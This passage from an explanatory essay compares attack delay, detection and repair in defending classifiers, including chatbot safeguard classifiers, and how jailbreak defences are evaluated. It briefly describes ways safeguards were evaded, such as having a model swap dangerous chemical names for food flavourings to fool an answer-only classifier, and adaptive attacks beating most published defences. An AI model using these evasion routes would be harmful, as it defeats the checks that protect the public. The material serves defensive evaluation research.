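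| Handwritten 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Withholding features did not prevent evasion, and the attack rate on the deployed classifier stayed at about 0.99. But margin density rose by 0.28 on average, and the share of attacks that passed outside the margin fell from about 88% to 60%. A defender who checked the margin would still miss most individual attacks, but a campaign of many attacks should produce many inputs on which the ensemble's members disagree.

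Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points on every dataset, but even a loss that small can mean many more mistakes. The error rate rose from 6.9% to 10.6% on the phishing data, and tenfold, from 0.5% to 5.1%, on the handwritten 1s and 7s. The approach works well only when the data contain enough redundant information for each half to classify inputs by itself, as the synthetic and CAPTCHA data do.

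The second model would have rejected between 33% and 68% of the attacks that passed the first. It probably didn't reject more because the attacker starts from legitimate inputs, and blends of these keep some realistic values even for features the attacker knows nothing about.

The defender could use this second model immediately by accepting only inputs that pass both models. That would block many current attacks, but each rejection would also reveal something about the withheld features, and a determined attacker could eventually learn to imitate those too. Keeping the second model out of the decision gives up some protection now so that the defender has a reliable way to detect attacks and repair the classifier later. Sethi and Kantardzic made this choice in their Predict-Detect system, where the hidden model only raises alarms.

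### When attackers learn the withheld features

The benefit lasts only while attackers don't know which features the defender has withheld, or at least don't imitate them. If they learned to imitate every feature, margin density would presumably return to the full classifier's values, between 0.002 and 0.22, and the attack rate on the second model would rise towards that on the first. The defender would have accepted a less accurate classifier for no benefit, and would have no features left to retrain with that attackers don't already imitate.

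Sethi and colleagues say that their design doesn't conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker may know that all the features exist and is only misled about which ones matter. But it's hard to hide which features matter, because that depends on how legitimate and malicious inputs differ. Anyone with a similar collection of emails can estimate each feature's importance without probing the classifier, and a spammer can suspect without experimenting that the sender's reputation matters.

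Designers also have to choose how many of the important features to hide. Sethi and Kantardzic tested Predict-Detect with 10%, 25% and 50% of them hidden, using streams with one simulated attack each. Accuracy over the stream was slightly higher with 10% hidden than with 50% on nearly every dataset, because the visible model had more features to use. But hiding only 10% also led to false alarms. The system raised two alarms on the phishing data and three on the handwritten 0s and 8s, although each stream contained only one attack. They recommend hiding 25% to 50%.

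The attacker in the experiment never tried to guess the hidden features, so the experiment did not test the main reason to hide more of them. On the synthetic data, hiding 10% means hiding one feature out of ten, so one correct guess would remove the whole defence. With 50% hidden, an attacker would have to guess five features correctly. A fairer test would also include an attacker who knows which features are hidden.

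### Later evidence

Few later studies test the claim directly, but several have examined whether making a classifier harder to evade weakens it in other ways. Most concern adversarial training of image classifiers, in which the defender slightly alters each training image in the way most likely to cause an error, then trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly.

Adversarial training can make a classifier reveal more about its training data. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six methods of making classifiers robust and measured how well an attacker could tell whether a given image was in the training set. Their score, the membership inference advantage, is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. All six methods increased it, by a factor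 of up to 4.5 on a set of face photographs and up to 3.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Song and colleagues explain that robust training makes the classifier give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image, which gives each image more influence on the classifier.

This resembles the link between evasion resistance and the attacker's certainty in the toy model. However, the attacker in this test already has the image and only wants to know whether the defender used it, while a spammer needs to find out what legitimate mail looks like.

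Robust classifiers may also be easier to copy. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, queried image classifiers with unrelated pictures and trained copies on the scores they returned. With 15,000 queries to an ordinary classifier of house numbers, the copy agreed with the original on 57.5% of test images, compared with 59.7% to 65.8% for adversarially trained versions. With 50,000 queries, agreement was 84.8% for the ordinary classifier and 84.6% to 87.4% for the adversarially trained ones, so one robust classifier was very slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. The trade-off between resisting evasion and resisting reverse engineering seems real here, but it is small and shrinks as the attacker makes more queries.

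Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of robust classifiers were robust. An attacker who copies a robust classifier to find inputs that fool it would therefore need less effort to make the copy but more effort to find those inputs.

Other work suggests that resistance and repair can go together. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who discovers new kinds of attack one after another. The defender's goal includes recovery, so it tolerates a higher error rate for a fixed grace period after each discovery, then sets a stricter limit for all the attacks known so far. Repairing the existing classifier by training it further on the new attack tends to weaken its resistance to earlier ones.

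To reduce this forgetting, they add a penalty to the training objective:

R = average over training images of the largest ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

where h(x) is the list of scores the classifier gives to image x, and x′ is any altered version that the attack allows. The penalty discourages the scores from moving far when someone alters the image. They prove that the gap in performance between two attacks is limited by how far each can move the scores, apart from a term for sampling error. Across a sequence of attacks, the penalty improved accuracy against the worst of them by 5.48%. Each repair took 10 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for the original training.

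So the property that made these classifiers harder to evade also made them easier to repair, the opposite of what Sethi and colleagues' work suggests. But in these experiments an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, and a good enough classifier can still label it correctly, so data nullification can't occur. Dai and colleagues also assume that the defender learns of each new attack, so their experiments don't test detection.

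*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that detecting altered inputs and classifying them correctly are equivalent tasks, if we ignore differences in computation and a factor of two in the size of the alterations. If a system either classifies an altered image correctly or raises an alarm, for every alteration up to a certain size, then a classifier exists that gives the right answer without any alarm for alterations up to half that size. That classifier may take far too much computation to run, so a trade-off is still possible in practice. But in principle, a defender can't give up much resistance to evasion and still have perfect detection.

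The proof concerns alarms about single inputs and holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Withheld features avoid its conclusion only if they stay secret. If they reliably identified attacks even when the attacker knew about them, the defender could include them in the classifier and reject the attacks.

Attackers also have to trade strength against detectability, which makes a strict classifier look better than the toy model suggests. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied poisoning and found that the most damaging training examples lay so far from the normal data that a simple outlier detector caught them, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden had to use weaker ones. Their experiments don't cover evasion, but a spammer who imitates legitimate mail perfectly, the worst breach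 in the toy model, also has to leave out most of the sales pitch.

### Trade-offs in safeguard classifiers

Safeguard classifiers check every exchange with a chatbot, so speed and cost matter as well as accuracy. *RealGuard* (2026), for example, presents a safeguard model mainly in terms of its accuracy and speed. The model's largest version had an F1 score of 82.8 on users' requests and took 57 milliseconds per decision. GuardReasoner, an earlier model, scored 81.0 and took 792 milliseconds. Neither figure measures how long the model would withstand an attacker who studies it.

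The Anthropic study by Cunningham and colleagues reports cost alongside a measure of resistance to human attackers. The number of attempts per high-risk vulnerability rose almost fourfold from the earlier design to the production version. The table shows how cost and refusals changed over the same sequence of designs.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier design | Refusals per million requests in real traffic |
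|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 380 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 360 |
| Production version | 3.5% | 500 |

The exchange classifier's extra resistance required 50% more computation. The production version improved on the earlier design in all three respects, and its only visible drawback was that it refused more requests than the two-stage version. Part of the improvement came from newer underlying models and more efficient software, which can ease a trade-off without any change in design.

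The two-stage arrangement also helped. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computation but doesn't inconvenience the user, so that stage can flag more exchanges. In the production version, it passes about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage.

The production version's first stage is a simple linear classifier that reads the language model's internal activity. The second stage adds a separate language model that reads the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the errors of these two were more independent of each other than those of two text-reading classifiers, and combining the two classifiers worked better than using either alone. Sethi and colleagues need the same kind of independence for the features they withhold, but Anthropic's system combines both scores for every exchange that reaches the second stage, with weights of 0.55 for the linear classifier and 0.45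 for the text-reading model. Because the system holds neither component in reserve, attackers can in principle learn about both from its refusals. This seems the right choice where a single breach could be very harmful. Keeping one component back makes more sense for a spam filter, which can tolerate some breaches while it gathers evidence.

The comparison doesn't cover how easy the remaining attacks are to detect or recover from, so it can't show whether greater resistance made either harder. But the weaknesses that led to the exchange classifier fit the pattern Sethi and colleagues describe. The earlier design judged the model's answers separately from the questions. Some attackers got past it by having the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent ones, such as food flavourings. The result could look like a harmless recipe to a classifier that saw only the answer, and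 further training on the same information might not have helped much. Anthropic repaired this by showing the classifier the question as well, which in effect gave it a new feature. The attacks that survived a strict classifier were harder to recognise, but the defender could still recover because the classifier hadn't yet used all the relevant information.

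## Combining the measures: time under breach, losses and fair comparison

A defender choosing between two classifiers may find that one takes longer to break and the other is quicker to repair. To decide which is better, the defender has to put the measures on one scale. Time is the obvious choice, because the defender can measure attack delay, detection and repair in hours.

### Time-based security

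Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied this idea to computer networks. A system counts as secure if

P > D + R

where P is the time its protection holds, D is the time the defender needs to detect an attack and R is the time needed to respond. The rule comes from physical security. A bank vault doesn't have to be impossible to open, as long as the police arrive before the burglar's torch gets through the door.

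In a later article, Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop with an ordinary glass window. A hammer breaks the window at once, so P is 0. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take about two minutes, so the robbers have 121 seconds inside, which Schwartau calls the exposure time. He recommends assuming that P is 0 for networks too. In a short piece for Times Higher Education, he said that protection can't be measured and urged companies to speed up detection and response instead. This is too pessimistic for classifiers, since testers can now measure attack delay in hours and dollars.

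The formula has a different weakness. It holds only if P and D start at the same moment. A vault's alarm can go off as soon as the burglar starts, but an attack on a classifier starts with probes, and if the defender can't tell these from ordinary traffic, detection begins only after an attack has worked. Suppose a spam filter takes 40 hours to break, and its owner needs 3 hours to notice the spam and 2 hours to repair the filter. The filter easily satisfies the formula, but spam still gets through for 5 hours.

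Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, model a defender who can't detect attacks in progress. The attacker starts an attack every t_A hours, and the defender checks the system every t_D hours. If the defender always finds and repairs a breach before the next attack starts, the defender controls the system for this share of the time:

(t_A − t_D/2 − D − R) / t_A

After a breach, half a checking interval passes on average before the next check, which then takes D hours to find the problem. Protection time doesn't appear in the formula because longer protection delays each breach without shortening it, and this attacker starts new attacks on a fixed schedule however long each one takes.

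Checks also cost money. For a spam filter, a check could involve a person labelling a sample of the accepted mail. If one check costs as much as c hours of breach, the best interval between checks is √(2 × c × t_A), provided the defender still catches every breach in time. With an attack every 200 hours and a check that costs as much as one hour of breach, the best interval is 20 hours.

Real figures for these times are scarce. Farhang and Grossklags found 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database. Only 150 of them had an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. Only five had an exact figure for how long the attackers took to extract data, which ranged from two days to two months. These were break-ins to organisations, and the database contains only breaches that somebody eventually noticed, so the figures can't be used as estimates for classifiers. But they suggest that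 detection can take far longer than the attack.

Another easy mistake is to combine times measured from different starting points. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models in research on software flaws, found that software makers took a median of 96 to 119 days to fix a reported flaw in every year from 2016 to 2026. Among flaws that soon appeared on a list of those under attack, the median time from public record to listing was 2 to 5 days. The first period starts when somebody reports the flaw to the maker, and the second starts when the flaw enters the public record, often only once a fix is ready. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that attackers had a three-month head start.

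### The share of time under breach

Attackers who keep returning put a classifier through the same cycle again and again. Let P now be the attack delay, D the time from the first successful attack to the alarm, and R the time from the alarm to a working classifier. If attackers start again as soon as the repair is complete, then

Share of time under breach = (D + R) / (P + D + R)

Of Facebook's four phases, D covers Attack, R covers Detect, and P covers Defense and Mutate. When the times vary from cycle to cycle, their averages give the long-run share. The two classifiers below are invented.

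| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack delay (P) | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Detection time (D) | 60 hours | 3 hours |
| Repair time (R) | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of time under breach | 80/120 = 67% | 5/15 = 33% |
| Breaches per year | 73 | 584 |
| Hours under breach per year | 5,840 | 2,920 |

The second classifier spends half as much time under breach as the first, even though attackers break it four times as quickly and eight times as often. A defender who looked only at attack delay would choose the first.

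The share depends only on the ratio of P to D + R, so doubling the attack delay lowers it as much as halving the time for detection and repair. Either change would reduce the first classifier's share from 67% to 50%. But the longer delay would reduce the number of breaches to about 55 a year, while faster detection and repair would raise it to about 110, because each cycle would be shorter.

Detecting probes affects the result through P. If the defender catches half of the attackers just before they succeed, and those attackers have to start over, the second classifier's attack delay effectively doubles to 20 hours and its share of time under breach falls to 20%.

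Difficulty of reverse engineering has no separate term, but it affects the others. If attackers can reuse what they learned before a repair, P shrinks from one round to the next. Once the second classifier's attack delay falls to 2.5 hours, it too is under breach 67% of the time. A well-informed attacker may also achieve data nullification, which makes R very long. If this happened in one breach out of 100, the second classifier would last about two months on average before such a breach, and the first about 16 months. The proportion of breaches that lead to data nullification may differ between designs, since in the toy model of Sethi and colleagues the strictest classifier lets through only perfect imitations.

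The model also treats a classifier as either working or broken. When attackers get only some of their inputs through, the defender can multiply each hour under breach by the effective attack rate.

### From hours to losses

Let L be the loss per hour of breach, K the cost of one repair and F the hourly cost of false alarms. Then

Average loss per hour = [L × (D + R) + K] / (P + D + R) + F

If L is $100 and K is $200, the first classifier loses about $68 an hour and the second about $47, not counting false alarms. But the second needs eight times as many repairs, so it becomes more expensive if a repair costs more than about $570.

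False alarms can also reverse the ranking. The second classifier's quick detection may come from a sensitive alarm that blocks more legitimate mail. If the filter handles 10,000 legitimate messages an hour and each wrongly blocked message costs $1, the second classifier loses its advantage once its false positive rate is about 0.22 percentage points higher than the first's.

Assuming a constant hourly loss is reasonable for ordinary spam but not for every attack. In the Facebook phishing campaign, the attackers used each stolen account to steal more. If the loss from a breach grows with the square of its duration, the first classifier's losses are 32 times the second's, leaving aside repairs and false alarms. If thieves do all their damage in the first few minutes of a breach, only the number of breaches matters, and the second classifier's losses are eight times the first's.

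The number of breaches matters most when the harm is irreversible. Suppose each breach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Over a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 7% with the first classifier and 44% with the second. If the first breach is certain to cause a disaster, detection and repair come too late, and only attack delay matters. The first classifier is better in both cases, but few people would accept its 7% yearly risk of disaster or its attack delay of 40 hours.

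This reasoning assumes that the harm happens quickly. If an attacker needs 24 hours of uninterrupted access to cause the harm, the second classifier is safer even if the harm is irreversible, because its breaches last only five hours.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case of this kind. A hypothetical company wants to show that its chatbot adds little to the risk of a novice causing large-scale harm. Red-teamers attack the safeguards, and the company records how long they take to get answers to a given number of harmful requests. It measures the delay from closed accounts in a separate test and adds it. If a harmful project needs r answers and a novice can use Q of them a day, the project takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The yearly risk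 is

Risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

with the average taken over how long different people are willing to keep trying. If a project takes 30 days and evasion adds another 60, the safeguards stop everybody who would give up between day 30 and day 90.

Clymer and colleagues then simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the company's limit because harmful projects take time to complete, so a company that responds within one month would be fast enough. The three months come from illustrative inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also leave open how to handle harms that need only a few answers, for which a one-month response would be far too slow.

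### When reacting is nearly as good as planning

Barth and colleagues proved that a defender who learns from attacks can eventually do nearly as well as one who follows the best fixed plan.

Their model represents a system as a network of states, such as "the attacker controls the web server", joined by steps the attacker can take. An attack is a path through the network that earns a reward at each state it reaches. Each step has an attack surface, which represents how hard it is to defend. The attacker pays

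Cost of an attack = Σ (budget spent on the step / attack surface of the step)

summed over the steps in the path. For a spam filter, the routes might be text, images and links, and the budget might be analysts' hours.

The learning defender gives each route a weight and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. If the attack surfaces are equal, each attack multiplies the weight of the route it used by the same factor. With a factor of 1.25, four attacks through images and one through text produce weights of 2.44 and 1.25, so images receive 66% of the budget. Moving the whole budget to the most recently attacked route would leave the others undefended. The factor gets closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so the defender responds less to each new attack.

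The attacker's return is guaranteed to be at most 1 + ε times its value under the best fixed plan, even if the attacker sees the defender's allocation before every attack, but this guarantee can take a long time to apply. The number of attacks the theorem requires grows roughly as 1/ε² when ε is small, and the 1/ε in the paper's introduction is only a minimum. For a network of ten steps, with a single entry step whose attack surface is 1, about 780 attacks are enough to bring the return to at most twice its value under the best fixed plan, and about 23,500 are enough to bring it within 10% of that value. If each breach counts as one attack, the first classifier would take more than ten years to reach 780 attacks and the second about 16 months. These are worst-case figures, and a defender may learn much faster in practice.

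The best fixed plan is also a demanding standard, because choosing it requires complete knowledge of the system. Suppose one of ten routes that are equally easy to defend leads to something valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one must divide the budget equally, so the attacker's return is ten times what it would be against a planner who knew. The learning defender discovers the valuable route by watching where attackers go.

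For classifiers, whether the theorem's assumptions hold matters more than its arithmetic. It assumes that no attack is catastrophic and that the defender sees each attack before choosing the next allocation, so a filter whose owner takes 60 hours to notice a breach doesn't fit the model well. It also assumes that the defender can move the budget freely. Analysts can switch from text to images the next morning, but a company can't immediately use a feature it has never collected. The model also assumes that each extra dollar spent on a route raises the attacker's cost by the same amount, which isn't true for data nullification because extra labels don't help against it.

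### What a fair comparison must fix

The values of P, D and R come from tests, so two classifiers can be compared only if their tests are comparable. The tests must first share a definition of success, including how many attempts the attacker gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

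Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B a set of requests without a jailbreak. In an earlier study, 31% of these requests had succeeded on a single attempt. With 50 attempts each, at a setting that makes the answers more varied, 83% succeeded.

Errors by the program that judges the answers can create a difference where none exists. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

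Measured rate = (share of real successes recognised) × α + (share of failures mistaken for successes) × (1 − α)

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Testers can correct for this by having people check a sample of answers from each system, estimating the two shares from that sample, and solving the equation for α.

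The two classifiers must also have the same false positive rate on the same legitimate traffic. Otherwise the stricter one looks more secure partly because it refuses more legitimate requests. Anthropic's prototype, for example, withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused 44% of ordinary requests.

The attackers' knowledge and budget must match too, and each attack has to suit the defence it is meant to break. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero, typically against a fixed collection of known attacks or a generic automated search. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing attack methods to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found successful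 attacks in every case tested. A fixed collection mainly tests whether a defence recognises old attacks, so a low success rate for those attacks is weak evidence of security.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against one defence that relied on a hidden check, a program that knew nothing about the check succeeded in 76% of its attacks, while a program that knew the full design succeeded in 95%. A report should therefore state whether the attacker knew the classifier's weights, saw its scores or saw only its final answers.

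These success rates don't measure attack delay. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort breaking them would take. They also warn against ranking the defences by their results, since the test sets differed. A fair comparison should use adapted attacks and report the time or money they took.

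Adapting the attacks creates another risk of unfairness, because a team that tries harder against one classifier makes it look weaker. Each classifier should get equally skilled attackers with the same hours and money. If one team attacks both, half its members should start with each classifier, since what they learn from the first will help them attack the second. Tests of detection need an attacker who knows about the alarm, and tests of repair need one who returns after the fix and uses everything learned in the previous round.

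Finally, the results need error margins. Suppose that testers break each of the two example classifiers five times and find average delays of 40 and 10 hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour of work, the 95% confidence interval for the average delay is about 20 to 123 hours for the first classifier and 5 to 31 hours for the second. Even if detection and repair times are known exactly, the share of time under breach could then be from 39% to 80% for the first and from 14% to 51% for the second. Five breaches of each classifier are therefore only just enough to tell the two apart.

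### Whether to publish a single score

A single score has practical advantages. Most people who buy a spam filter can't weigh four technical measures, and a regulator may need a threshold. A company that can choose which measure to advertise will choose its best one. Combining the measures also forces the score's designer to state how many hours of breach are as bad as one wrongly blocked email.

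But no score can suit every use. The second classifier is better against ordinary spam and the first against a fast, irreversible harm, so a ranking without a stated purpose will mislead some buyers. An average can also hide a weak spot. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. Extra safety training increased the computation needed overall, but some categories still took much less to break than others.

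Publishing the parts of the score could help attackers. The robbers in Schwartau's example allow themselves two minutes because they know roughly how long the police will take, and a spammer who knew a filter's average detection time could plan campaigns the same way.

The most defensible option is to publish a score for a stated use, such as a mail provider's expected hourly loss, along with the false positive rate, the error margins and the assumed losses. Other buyers can then substitute their own loss figures. The company can give exact detection times to customers and regulators in confidence. Where one breach could cause a disaster within hours, the score should instead be the chance that an attacker with a given budget gets through at all.
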